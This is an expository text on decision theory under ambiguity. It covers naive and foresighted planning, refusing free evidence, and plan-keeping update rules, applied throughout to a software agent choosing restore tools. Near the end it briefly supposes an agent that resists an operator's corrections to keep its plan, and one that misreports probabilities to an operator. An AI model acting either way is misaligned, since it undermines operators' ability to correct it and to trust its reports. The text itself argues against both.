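A **naive agent** chooses the plan that looks best now and chooses again later, without foreseeing that it may change its mind. Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that such an agent can end up worse off in every possible state than it needed to be. Their example carries over to task 1 if the agent has one more choice before the check. It can commit to tool A for free, which makes tool B unavailable, or pay a fee of 1 to keep both tools.

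Settling on tool A is worth 10/3. The naive agent thinks that if it pays the fee of 1, it will use tool B when needed. That plan is worth 20/3 − 1 = 17/3, so the agent pays. If the check then returns "not intact", tool A is worth 7/3 after the fee and tool B is worth −1, so the agent uses tool A.

| Course of action | Format A | Format B | Copy intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle on tool A at the start | 10 | 0 | 10 |
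| Pay, then use tool B if needed (the plan) | −1 | 9 | 9 |
| Pay, then use tool A if needed (what happens) | 9 | −1 | 9 |

Whichever state is true, the agent ends up worse off by exactly the fee than if it had settled on tool A. Decision theorists call such a choice strictly dominated, and no beliefs or attitude to ambiguity can justify it.

The agent would pay any fee below 10/3. If tool C is also available, the agent would pay up to 2/3 to keep tool B available instead of settling on tool C, and would then use tool C anyway. With maximum-likelihood updating, the problem occurs in task 2 instead, where the agent pays up to 10/3 to keep tool A available and then uses tool B, which it could have settled on for free.

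A Bayesian with a single prior can be just as naive and lose nothing, because it will carry out its plan. The loss occurs only when an agent reverses its plan without having foreseen that it would. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, therefore considers arguments about naive agents weaker objections to ambiguity-averse preferences than arguments that don't assume naivety, since failing to anticipate one's own choices is a fault whatever one's attitude to ambiguity.

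A software agent that replans after every output is naive in this sense if it treats its current plan as a forecast of what it will do. It might reserve a machine or request access rights for a step it will later drop. An unused tool in a log doesn't prove that the agent is naive, since sensible agents also prepare options that they turn out not to need. In the example, though, the agent won't use tool B whatever the result of the check.

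### A foresighted agent refuses a free check

A **foresighted agent**, called sophisticated in the literature, predicts its later choices and picks the best plan among those it will carry out. The economist Robert Strotz proposed this approach in 1955–56, and Siniscalchi applies it to ambiguity under the name consistent planning. The agent works backwards, using its updated priors to predict its last choice, then treating that choice as fixed and using its original priors to evaluate the first step.

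When deciding whether to pay the fee, this agent predicts that it will use tool A either way. Settling on tool A is worth 10/3 and paying is worth 7/3, so it settles and avoids the dominated outcome.

Now suppose there is no fee, the check is optional, and running either tool on an intact copy does no harm. If the agent skips the check, it learns nothing new before acting, so it still prefers tool B and uses it. If it runs the check, it will use tool A after "not intact".

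| First step | What the agent then does | Format A | Format B | Copy intact | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the check | uses tool B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20/3 |
| Run the check | uses tool A if needed | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10/3 |

The agent therefore skips a free check and would pay up to 10/3, a third of the full payoff, to avoid seeing the result. Al-Najjar and Weinstein give the same example with Ellsberg's urn. With tool C available, the agent would pay up to 2/3 to avoid the check in task 1 and up to 4/3 in task 2.

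This is a problem for an agent that is supposed to check before it acts. Suppose restoring over an intact copy does damage worth h, between 0 and 10, so the payoff in that state falls to 10 − h if the agent runs a tool without checking. Skipping the check and using tool B is then worth (2/3)(10 − h), which is more than 10/3 if h is below 5. In that case the agent skips the check, even though it thinks the probability of an intact copy may be as high as 2/3 and the damage could remove nearly half the full payoff.

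If h is above 5, the agent prefers tool A with or without the check. Running the check and skipping it are both worth 10/3, because the worst prior for tool A makes an intact copy impossible. The agent is then indifferent between them, so it does not strictly prefer to run the check at any level of damage. When the agent skips the check because it foresees how it would respond to the result, an operator reading the log might mistake this for carelessness.

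### Is it irrational to refuse information?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that a statistician who chose not to look at free data should be embarrassed, and so should anyone willing to pay not to see evidence. They find the refusal especially odd in a theory meant to model a lack of reliable information, since one would expect information to be at least as valuable under ambiguity as under risk.

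Siniscalchi replies that the agent skips the check so that it can commit itself to tool B, not to avoid information for its own sake. If it skips the check, it knows less when it picks a tool, but it picks by its original preferences rather than its updated ones. He compares the agent to someone who prefers an even chance of 10 or nothing to a sure 2. That person need not like risk, since the gamble also pays more on average.

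Siniscalchi would isolate the agent's attitude to information by letting it choose between complete plans that it must then carry out. In task 1, "run the check, then use tool B if needed" and "skip the check and use tool B" are both worth 20/3, so the agent is indifferent. More generally, information can't hurt an agent that can commit to any plan, because the agent can choose a plan that ignores the information.

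A software agent may be able to make such a commitment easily. It could write a script that runs the check and, if the result is "not intact", starts tool B without returning control to the agent. The script is worth 20/3 in task 1 and never restores over an intact copy, so the agent prefers it to skipping the check whenever an unnecessary restore does damage.

Siniscalchi also points out that the information in Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example is useless, since each plan pays the same with or without it. He offers a modified tree in which information is useful. In the restore task, this would mean that tool B destroys an intact copy, leaving a payoff of 0, while tool A leaves it alone. The agent's options in task 1 are then worth:

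- 10/3 without the check, using tool A (tool B is worth 0).
- 20/3 with the check, if the agent can commit to using tool B only when the copy is damaged.
- 10/3 with the check but no commitment, because the agent will use tool A after "not intact".

The information is worth 10/3 to an agent that can commit, and being unable to commit cancels exactly that amount. The foresighted agent is therefore indifferent to the check. Siniscalchi mentions an example with four states in which the check keeps part of its value, so ambiguity aversion doesn't always lead an agent to refuse it. The economist Sophie Bade describes preferences under which information is valuable in all but special cases. Her agents are dynamically inconsistent only in that they don't update their preferences when they learn the result of an independent randomisation, such as a coin toss.

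Siniscalchi's reply explains the agent's motive well, because the agent no longer minds the check once it can commit. It is a weaker defence of the agent's behaviour, because in the modified tree any downside to running the check, even a moment's delay, would make the agent skip it, though the check could have been worth 10/3 to the agent.

In the original example, an agent that pays 1 to skip the check gets −1, 9 or 9 in the three states. The plan "run the check, then use tool B if needed" would have given it 0, 10 or 10, and only its own later preference prevented it from following that plan. Siniscalchi rejects naive agents on the grounds of strict dominance. The foresighted agent avoids the same objection only if plans it predicts it won't follow don't count as available.

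The dispute is therefore about whether an agent should treat its later preferences as a fixed constraint. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept commitment in games, where it can influence an opponent, and against temptation, since a smoker can't reason away a craving. But they think an agent constructs its way of modelling uncertainty and can change it if it dislikes the consequences.

Siniscalchi agrees about games, but he sees no useful distinction between a craving and a preference for one bet over another, because both come from processes in the brain. He thinks that when an agent has reconsidered its preferences and kept them, paying to skip the check is like throwing away cigarettes, because both remove an option that the agent expects to choose but would rather not choose.

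For AI agents, the answer depends on whether the developer or the agent is deciding. A developer who wrote the updating rule can rewrite it, and would have little reason to build an agent that gives something up to avoid its own checks. An agent in the middle of a task may be unable to change how it will respond to a message. Its best option is then to plan around that response, as Siniscalchi recommends.

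Both sides make concessions. In *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) credit the field's pioneers Gilboa, Schmeidler and Truman Bewley with exposing weaknesses in the Bayesian method, which doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how to form them. Siniscalchi doubts that abstract argument can settle which theory is best, and hopes that evidence about how people choose will help.

### Hill's reappraisal

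Hill argues that dynamic consistency is about plans, so it should apply only to the situations the agent itself expects and plans for. Both sides take for granted the usual definitions, which apply it to whichever set of messages the theorist has chosen.

Suppose the agent in the restore task thinks the check may time out and report nothing. It then envisages three situations: "intact", "not intact" and no report. In task 1, it would prefer tool A after "not intact" and tool B after no report. Hill's version of dynamic consistency requires the agent to prefer an option now if it will prefer that option in every situation it envisages. Because the agent's later preferences differ between these situations, the condition allows it to prefer tool B at the start.

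The numbers in Hill's investor example fit this case. The chance of no report is 2/3, the chance of an "intact" report is between 1/12 and 1/6, and the remaining probability is on "not intact". Combining these probabilities with the agent's priors in each situation gives a starting set under which, in task 1, tool A is worth about 3.9 and tool B about 5.3. In task 2, tool A is worth about 2.8 and tool B nothing. The agent therefore makes both Ellsberg choices while satisfying consequentialism and Hill's condition.

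Hill proves that if the agent is certain the check will report either "intact" or "not intact", his condition requires the agent's set of priors to be rectangular. He therefore interprets a non-rectangular set as a sign that the theorist may have drawn the wrong decision tree. This warning is useful for tasks involving software tools, which often fail to report what an agent expects. But in the restore task the agent knows exactly what the check can report, so Hill's condition rules out its original set of priors.

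Hill also thinks the usual argument about refusing information is wrong to evaluate both options with the same priors. An agent that has agreed to run the check knows which messages may follow, so its set of priors must be rectangular, while an agent that has declined can keep the original set. Hill compares this to buying insurance, where the buyer should evaluate a policy using the probability of damage given that they have it. He proves that a consistent maxmin agent never refuses information, whatever options it will face, exactly when its set of priors after accepting would lie inside its set after declining.

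In the restore-task version of his example, the agent already expects a report on whether the backup is in format A, and someone offers it the check on the live copy.

- If the agent will receive both reports, it still gives format A a probability of 1/3 and now gives an intact copy a probability between 2/9 and 4/9. These priors all lie inside the original set, so it never refuses the check.
- If the check will replace the report on the format, the probability of format A ranges from 2/15 to 4/5. In task 2, accepting the check is worth 4/3 and declining it is worth 10/3, so the agent declines.

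Hill concludes that ambiguity-averse agents refuse information only if accepting it means losing other information they expected to receive. This explains the second case well, but it doesn't fit the agent that skips the check in task 1. That agent expects no other report, and by running the check it would lose only its knowledge that format A has probability 1/3.

The comparison with insurance is also weak, because insurance can make owners less careful and so change the chance of damage, whereas reading the state of a live copy doesn't change the backup's format. Hill notes that the agent's set of priors can always be revised to make the check acceptable, for instance by reducing it to any single prior from the original set. But single priors are the only rectangular subsets in the restore task, so the agent would have to give up its ambiguity aversion to be sure of never refusing the check.

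### Free evidence for imprecise believers

Philosophers discuss the same problem as a question about free evidence. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a Bayesian with a single prior never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, explain the proof with a table of each option's expected utility given each possible observation, with options as rows and observations as columns.

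Without the evidence, the agent must pick one row and receives its average. Seeing the evidence first lets it pick the best cell in each column, so the average it receives can't be lower. This proof holds only if the agent uses the same prior throughout the table, and a maxmin agent may use a different one for each row and column.

Bradley and Steele give an example with two urns of ten marbles each, which together contain ten black and ten white marbles in an unknown arrangement. A fair coin selects an urn, and a marble is drawn from it. A bet pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Black has a probability of exactly 1/2, so the bet has an expected value of 1. If a maxmin agent learns which urn the coin selected, dilation widens that probability to anything from 0 to 1. The bet's worst-case expected value is then −1, so the agent refuses it. An agent that foresees this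 would pay almost 1 not to learn which urn was selected.

Bradley and Steele explain why the agent can decline evidence that it would look at if it held any single prior in its set. They treat the priors as members of a committee. Each member would want the evidence if he or she alone could decide about the bet afterwards. But the committee will decide by the maxmin rule and refuse the bet whichever urn it was, so every member votes against learning. In task 1, the same committee would be split over the check, because members who give format B a probability below 1/3 want the agent to use tool A anyway.

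Bradley and Steele present the problem as three claims that can't all be true:

- Paying to avoid free evidence is irrational.
- A rational agent may have imprecise beliefs.
- Every plausible decision rule for imprecise beliefs allows the agent to pay to avoid free evidence.

They keep the second claim and weaken the first. Their preferred rule excludes an option only if another is better under every prior. They prove that this rule never requires an agent to pay to avoid evidence, though it sometimes permits the agent to do so. They think it is acceptable for a rule to permit such payments but not to require them.

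In *Trust the Evidence*, Molinari (2023) accepts that Good's theorem fails for imprecise beliefs and looks for another way to express the idea that rational agents value evidence. He argues that rational agents should defer to their better-informed selves, and shows that those with imprecise beliefs do.

In the restore task, Bradley and Steele's rule always allows the agent to run the check. For each prior, the tool that is better under that prior is still permitted after "not intact", so skipping the check can't be better under every prior. The rule also allows the agent to give up as much as 10/3 to skip the check, because the agent can't predict which tool it will use, and the two plans differ in value by that much under some priors. A designer could add a rule that favours checking when both options are permitted.

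Breaking ties this way doesn't settle which tool the agent uses afterwards. In the first example of this section, Bradley and Steele's rule would let the agent pay the fee to keep tool B and then use tool A. Each step is permissible, but together they give the agent the same dominated outcome as the naive agent.

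## Can the agent keep its plan by letting ruled-out branches count?

A naive agent may pay for a tool it won't use, and a foresighted agent may pay to avoid a free check. A **plan-keeping agent** does neither, because it adjusts its later preferences so that it carries out its original plan. It does this by giving up consequentialism. After the check returns "not intact", it still counts what its plan would have earned if the copy had been intact.

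### Keeping the original ranking

In the most direct method, the agent keeps its set of priors unchanged, fills in the payoff that the ruled-out branch would have given, and ranks its remaining options as parts of whole plans. For an intact copy, it fills in 10 in task 1 and 0 in task 2, which restores the values from before the check. The agent therefore uses tool B in task 1 (20/3 against 10/3) and tool A in task 2 (10/3 against 0), as planned. Adding tool C changes neither choice.

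In *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2008) trace this method to Mark Machina, who proposed it for choices with known odds. They object that the later preferences may no longer fit the kind of model the agent started with. Suppose tool B in task 1 earned 20 instead of 10 with format B. The agent would still value it at 20/3, because the worst prior would now give format B probability 0 and an intact copy probability 2/3. A maxmin agent that considered only the two formats would have to value the improved tool twice as highly as the old one. So no set of priors over the two formats can reproduce the plan-keeping agent's preferences.

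### Dropping the priors that would overturn the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff keep both the maxmin rule and Bayes' rule, but let the agent choose which priors to update. The choice depends on the message, the plan and the options that were available. Their **ambiguity-maximising rule** keeps as many priors as it can. Siniscalchi describes it in three steps:

1. Find the priors in the original set under which the plan is the best one available.
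2. Among those priors, find the lowest expected payoff that the plan gives after the message.
3. Apply Bayes' rule to every original prior that gives the plan at least this much after the message, and discard the rest.

In task 1, tool B is the better tool if format B's probability q is at least 1/3. At q = 1/3, the two formats are equally likely after "not intact", so tool B is worth 5. The agent therefore keeps every prior with q of at least 1/3. Under the worst of these priors for each tool, tool B is worth 5 and tool A is worth 10/3, so the agent keeps its plan. In task 2, the same steps keep the priors with q of at most 1/3, which favour tool A.

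For the corresponding urn, Al-Najjar and Weinstein use a looser limit of 1/6. If the agent keeps every q of at least 1/6 in task 1, format A's updated probability ranges from 1/3 to 2/3. Both tools are then worth 10/3, so the agent is indifferent and can follow its plan. Siniscalchi repeats the 1/6 limit, although his own description of the rule gives 1/3. The difference matters if the agent can toss a coin to choose its tool, as Hanany and Klibanoff assume. A fair toss is worth 5 after "not intact", so an agent that kept the priors between 1/6 and 1/3 would prefer the toss to its plan.

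The table gives the largest set of priors that the agent can keep in each task without abandoning its plan.

| Options after "not intact" | Priors kept in task 1 | Priors kept in task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool A or B | q from 1/6 to 2/3 | q from 0 to 2/3 |
| Tool A, tool B or a coin toss | q from 1/3 to 2/3 | q from 0 to 1/3 |
| Tool A, B or C | q from 1/2 to 2/3 | q from 0 to 2/9 |

With tool C available, the two tasks have no retained prior in common.

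The 2008 paper extends this approach to the smooth ambiguity model. After an observation E, the agent multiplies the weight on each candidate prior by the probability that the prior gave E, as Bayes' rule requires. It then multiplies by a correction:

φ′(the plan's expected utility under the prior) / φ′(the plan's expected utility under the prior, given E)

The function φ represents the agent's aversion to ambiguity, and φ′ is its slope. Finally, the agent rescales the weights to sum to 1.

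Hanany and Klibanoff work through an example with the same structure as the restore task. The agent starts with equal weights on two priors, which give format B probabilities of 2/9 and 4/9. In both tasks, Bayes' rule alone would put a weight of about 0.417 on the 2/9 prior after "not intact". With the correction, that weight is about 0.376 in task 1 and 0.459 in task 2, so in each task the correction shifts weight towards the prior that favours the agent's plan. The final weights don't depend on the order in which the agent receives information, which is an advantage over maximum-likelihood updating.

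### Robust control and the chosen plan

The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent protect the plan in another way. In their robust control model, the agent has one reference model P and takes seriously every model within a fixed relative entropy of it. (Relative entropy measures how far one probability distribution is from another.) Epstein and Schneider set out how such an agent updates:

1. It chooses its best plan, h\*, by the maxmin rule and finds the worst model for that plan, Q\*.
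2. After each message, it measures the relative entropy between Q\* and P given the message.
3. It updates the models in its original set by Bayes' rule and keeps those that lie within this new distance of P.

Suppose an agent in task 2 has a reference model in which the three states are equally likely, and it plans to use tool C. The worst model for this plan makes an intact copy more likely. It doesn't change the relative odds of the two formats, because tool C earns 6 with either. After "not intact", the distance between Q\* and P is therefore zero, and the agent trusts the reference odds completely. It values tools A and B at 5 each and tool C at 6, so it follows its plan. If only tools A and B were installed and the agent planned to use tool A, the worst model would make format A less likely relative to format B, and the agent would still face some ambiguity after the message.

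This agent satisfies a weaker form of dynamic consistency, which imposes Epstein and Schneider's condition only on comparisons with h\* rather than on every pair of plans. This is enough for the agent to carry out h\*, but its ranking of two other plans can still reverse.

Epstein and Schneider doubt that carrying out one plan is much of an achievement. A Bayesian whose single prior was Q\* would also choose h\*, so a theorist needs some further reason to prefer the robust model. Epstein and Schneider also show what this kind of consistency implies for a consumer who plans spending over several periods, with one of two events occurring after the first period. If prices change in one event, and initial wealth is adjusted so that the consumer enters the other event with the same wealth and faces the same prices as before, the consumer's spending in that other event still changes, because the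 worst model for the whole plan has changed.

### The infra-Bayesian update

**Infra-Bayesianism** is a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses don't include an exact description of the world. It gives the agent an explicit record of the value in branches it didn't reach. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed the theory in a series of posts from 2020. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues restate its update in simplified form and build an agent that uses it.

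The agent stores a set of pairs (λμ, b) instead of a set of priors. In each pair, μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale factor and b is an offset, which is an amount of value already settled. The pair gives a payoff function f the value λE_μ[f] + b, and the agent uses the lowest value that any pair gives. When it observes an event, it changes each pair as follows:

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g))

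L is 1 for histories in which the event occurred and 0 for all others, and g is the payoff over whole histories. The first part of the new pair, λμL, keeps only the histories that fit the observation. The added term is the expected payoff from the histories the observation ruled out. Ordinary Bayesian updating discards this payoff.

The update never creates new extreme points, so the agent only has to track the pairs at the corners of its set. The restore task has two of these, one for q = 0 and one for q = 2/3. After "not intact" they become:

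| Original prior | Weight on format A | Weight on format B | Offset in task 1 | Offset in task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 20/3 | 0 |
| q = 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

In task 1, tool B is worth 0 + 20/3 under the first row and 20/3 + 0 under the second, so its value is 20/3. Tool A is worth 10 under the first row and 10/3 under the second, so its value is 10/3. In task 2 the offsets are zero, and the values are 10/3 for tool A and 0 for tool B. The offset preserves the hedge that made tool B attractive in task 1.

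The agent then rescales all values so that a payoff of 0 with either format is worth 0 and a payoff of 10 with either format is worth 10. This changes nothing in task 1 but multiplies every value in task 2 by 3, so tool A is now worth 10 there. The rescaled values match maximum-likelihood updating in task 1 and the optimistic rule of Gilboa and Schmeidler in task 2. One formula gives both results because it includes the payoff on the ruled-out branch.

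### The 2026 experiments

Aryal and colleagues test their agent mainly on bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several arms and each arm gives a reward with some probability. The program should reduce to Bayes' rule when the agent starts with a single pair, and in four two-armed bandits the agent's choices do exactly match those of a Bayesian agent.

In another bandit, the first arm pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process picks new probabilities at every step, so past results don't help predict future ones. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm and is sure of an average reward of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent in this comparison is certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some pick the first arm. The paper acknowledges that a Bayesian with a uniform prior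 would also have picked the second arm, so the comparison shows only that a badly chosen prior can do harm.

The most informative experiment uses a bandit with a trap. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents start with a probability that may be badly wrong. The table shows the results for agents that always pick the arm they currently value most.

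| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, correct prior | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, correct prior | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Bayesian agents with the wrong prior did about as badly when they explored by Thompson sampling, which means acting on a model drawn at random from their current beliefs. Their catastrophe rate was 64.5 per cent. In dangerous worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent matched a well-informed Bayesian and did far better than a misinformed one. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times that of the well-informed Bayesian. The figures suggest that the infra-Bayesian agent picked the worse arm almost every time.

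Aryal and colleagues also test their agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to its forecast of the agent's choice. The agent makes the best choice at every level of the predictor's accuracy, but it knows that accuracy and all the payoffs from the start, so it has nothing to learn.

These experiments don't test whether the agent keeps a plan, because the problems have no states. The paper leaves multi-step decisions to future work. It compares the agent with Bayesian agents, not with a maxmin agent that updates every prior and discards the ruled-out branches, so the results don't isolate the offset's effect. The argument that the offset prevents plan reversal therefore depends on the algebra. The agent's regret also still grows in proportion to time.

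### Does money already spent change the choice?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a plan-keeping agent will respond to sunk costs. In the restore task, suppose the agent starts in task 2 but can pay S before the check to turn it into task 1, where an intact copy earns 10. If it pays, its best plan is to use tool B, worth 20/3 − S. Otherwise, its best plan is to use tool A, worth 10/3, so it pays if S is below 10/3.

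At S = 3 the agent pays, and after "not intact" it uses tool B. At S = 4 it doesn't pay, and after "not intact" it uses tool A. In both cases it knows the same facts and has the same tools, and every remaining payoff differs only by the 3 it has already spent. Economics courses teach students to ignore sunk costs, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein think anyone who saw this pattern in their own choices would be embarrassed.

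Siniscalchi answers that the cost only determines whether the agent pays and has no direct effect on the later choice. If S were zero and someone else decided whether the agent was in task 1 or task 2, its later choices would differ in the same way. The arithmetic supports him, since the choice depends on what the money bought and not on how much the agent spent. An agent forced to pay 4 would value tool B at 8/3 and tool A at −2/3 as parts of its whole plan, so it would still use tool B.

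This reply rebuts the comparison with the sunk-cost fallacy, but the underlying complaint remains. Suppose an agent in task 1 has just read "not intact", and the operator mentions that an intact copy would have earned nothing after all. The remark doesn't change any payoff the agent can still receive, but a plan-keeping agent that recalculates will switch from tool B to tool A.

Hanany and Klibanoff defend such behaviour on the grounds that no other way of updating does better by the agent's original preferences. An agent that had to choose an updating rule in advance would therefore want one of theirs. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this circular, because people update their beliefs to find out what to do, but this agent must know what it will do before it can update. In their view, the rule amounts to making the best plan and sticking to it. That might be enough for a software agent, provided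 that its designer trusts the original set of priors more than any revision of it.

### The same message, different ambiguity

Siniscalchi thinks discarding priors has a deeper problem than the one in the sunk-cost example. In his own example, black has probability 1/3 and red has probability at most 1/3. The equivalent in the restore task is an agent that knows q is at most 1/3.

In task 1 the plans with tools A and B are now both worth 20/3, so tool B is among the best plans. If the agent adopts it, the ambiguity-maximising rule leaves only the prior with q = 1/3. After "not intact", the agent then treats the two formats as equally likely and perceives no ambiguity. In task 2 its best plan is tool A and it keeps every prior, so after the same message about the same backup it does perceive ambiguity, with format A's probability ranging from 1/2 to 1.

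This clashes with the usual view, going back to Ellsberg, that ambiguity depends on the quality of one's information. One could reply that the agent has also learned which payoff it missed or avoided. Siniscalchi rejects this because the agent knew that payoff all along. He adds that the problem is specific to ambiguity. If an agent's choices always reflect definite probabilities, it can let ruled-out branches affect those choices without changing how likely it thinks anything is.

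His worry is weaker for an agent that keeps every prior and carries an offset, because its beliefs about the formats are the same in both tasks and only the offset differs. In the original restore task, if an operator asks in task 1 how likely tool B is to work, an agent that has discarded priors to protect its plan might answer "at least 1/2", when its evidence supports anything from 0 to 2/3. A designer who wants honest reports should keep the priors used for reporting separate from those used for choosing.

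### What the agent has to remember

A Bayesian can discard a branch as soon as an observation rules it out, but a plan-keeping agent still needs to know what that branch would have earned. In longer tasks, that depends on what the agent would have done there. If a program shortens the agent's record of its work and deletes "an intact copy earns 10", the agent can no longer tell task 1 from task 2.

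Storing only the instruction "if not intact, use tool B" takes less memory, but it fails if tool B is missing. An agent that has kept its priors and the offset can work out its next best option, which in task 1 is tool C at 6, ahead of tool A at 10/3.

Planning also takes more computation. Al-Najjar and Weinstein note that a Bayesian can wait and solve only the situation that arises, while a plan-keeping agent must first find its best plan for the whole tree. With two possible outputs per call, a task of 20 calls has about a million branches. In *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs*, Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011) offer algorithms for the maxmin case that they describe as easy to implement. These make the updating practical, but they still require the options in the original problem, the best plan, or both as input.

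The agent also has no plan to keep after an observation to which every prior gave probability zero. Hanany and Klibanoff explicitly exclude such observations from their theory. For example, if the check in the restore task reports that the disk belongs to another customer, the agent has no instruction to follow or offset to carry forward, so it has to set up a new problem.

### Keeping a plan and accepting a correction

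An agent can keep its plan and still respond to evidence. "If not intact, use tool B" is already a response to evidence. Suppose the agent then finds a log entry proving that the backup is in format A. Tool B now earns nothing for certain and tool A earns 10, so tool A is better in both tasks, whatever the ruled-out branch would have earned. A complete plan would have included a case for this log entry, and it would have specified tool A there too.

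A user's correction usually changes the problem. If the operator forbids tool B, the agent has fewer options and should choose the best one left. If the operator says that the partial recovery from tool C is now worth 9, the payoffs change. In task 1, the value of tool C's plan rises to 9, above tool B's 20/3, so the agent should switch. The original plan was best for a problem the agent no longer faces, so dynamic consistency is no reason to continue it. If a designer implemented plan-keeping as a rule against changing course, the agent would resist its operator's corrections without any justification from the theory.

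## What happens to the worst case over hundreds of tool calls?

The restore task has one check and one choice of tool. Over hundreds of calls, an agent uses the same tools repeatedly and can learn how reliable they are. But a longer task also has more points at which one prior's probabilities for the early steps can be combined with another's for the later steps, so the rectangular hull can become much larger than the agent's original set of priors.

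### A tool of unknown reliability

Suppose a tool succeeds with a fixed probability θ. The agent knows only that θ lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and its set of priors contains one for each value in that range. It will call the tool twice. A matching bet earns 1 if both calls succeed or both fail. After the first call, the agent can still exchange the bet for a sure payoff.

If the success rate is θ, the bet wins with probability θ² + (1 − θ)². This is lowest at θ = 0.5, so the bet's worst-case value is 0.5 at the start. The bet then wins with probability θ after a success and 1 − θ after a failure. Full Bayesian updating keeps every θ, so the worst-case value falls to 0.2 after either result. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only θ = 0.8 after a success and only θ = 0.2 after a failure, so the worst-case value rises to 0.8.

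| Agent | Value at the start | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rectangular hull | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the sure payoff is 0.4, the full Bayesian agent plans to keep the bet but then takes the 0.4, whether the first call succeeds or fails. If the sure payoff is 0.6, the maximum-likelihood agent plans to take it but keeps the bet after either result. Both reversals are certain before the first call, as in dilation, but here the call gives real evidence about the tool, and the two rules err in opposite directions. Any single success rate gives the bet a starting value between 0.5 and 0.68. The full Bayesian agent values the bet at 0.2 after either result because it assumes a poor tool after a success and a good one after a failure.

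The cost can add up over a long task. A naive agent that updates every prior would pay up to 0.1 to keep the matching bet available alongside the sure 0.4, even though it will always take the 0.4. In a task with 50 unfamiliar tools and two calls to each, it could pay almost 5 in fees to collect sure payoffs totalling 20.

Kovach's threshold rule can remove the reversal in this example. With a threshold of 5/8, the agent keeps the rates of at least 0.5 after a success and those of at most 0.5 after a failure, so it values the bet at 0.5 throughout. But with the same threshold, the agent can still reverse its plan for other bets. Suppose that after the first call it can choose between a sure 0.3 and a bet that the second call will succeed. At the start, its best plan is to take the 0.3 after either result. After a success, it values the bet at 0.5 and abandons that plan, whereas a full Bayesian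 agent would keep to it.

### What the hull assumes about the tool

With the hull, the agent values the matching bet at 0.2 from the start, so it takes a sure 0.4 instead and never reverses that choice. The hull contains a model in which the tool's success rate is 0.2 after a success and 0.8 after a failure, which contradicts the agent's knowledge that the rate is fixed.

Epstein and Schneider (2003) study sets of this kind in *IID*. They change "identically" in the usual "independent and identically distributed" to "indistinguishably", because their agent has the same information about every trial but isn't sure that the trials are alike. It uses the same range of probabilities for the next trial whatever happened in earlier ones, so it never learns. It is certain only that the long-run share of successes will stay within that range, and it allows that this share may never converge.

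A smaller set would let the success rate differ between calls but not depend on earlier results. The matching bet's worst-case value is then 0.32, which occurs when the rate is 0.2 on one call and 0.8 on the other. This set is still not rectangular, because the bet's worst-case value falls to 0.2 after the first call. An agent with this set would plan to turn down a sure 0.3 after the first call, but would accept it when the time came.

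An agent's choices can reveal which kind of uncertainty it has. Suppose one bet wins if the first call succeeds and the second fails, and another wins if the first fails and the second succeeds. An agent with the fixed-rate set values each bet, and an even mixture of the two, at 0.16. An agent with the hull values each bet at 0.04 but the mixture at 0.1, so it prefers the mixture. Epstein and Schneider use this preference to separate trials that an agent regards as indistinguishable from those it regards as identical.

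### What the agent learns from ten calls

Suppose 8 of the first 10 calls succeed. Each prior in the fixed-rate set is certain of its own θ, so Bayes' rule can't change any of them. The full Bayesian agent's range for the next call's probability of success is still 0.2 to 0.8, and would be the same after a thousand calls. A maximum-likelihood agent becomes certain that the rate is 0.8, although a tool with a rate of 0.7 could easily have produced the same record.

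A threshold of one fifth gives a more sensible answer. The probability of a particular sequence with 8 successes and 2 failures is θ⁸(1 − θ)², which is highest at θ = 0.8. The agent keeps every success rate that makes the sequence at least a fifth as probable as it is at 0.8, which leaves rates from about 0.53 to 0.80.

Full Bayesian updating can also learn if each prior is spread over many rates. For example, suppose each prior treats the agent as if it had already seen two calls, with a share m of successes, where m can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. (Statisticians call these beta distributions.) The probability that the next call succeeds is then

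(2m + number of successes) / (2 + number of calls)

At the start this ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, as before, but the evidence soon outweighs the two imaginary calls.

| Set and updating rule | Next call succeeds, after 8 of 10 | Next call succeeds, after 80 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rates, full Bayesian | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.20 to 0.80 |
| Fixed rates, maximum likelihood | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Fixed rates, threshold of one fifth | 0.53 to 0.80 | 0.72 to 0.80 |
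| Spread-out priors, full Bayesian | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.79 to 0.80 |
| Hull of the fixed-rate set | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.20 to 0.80 |

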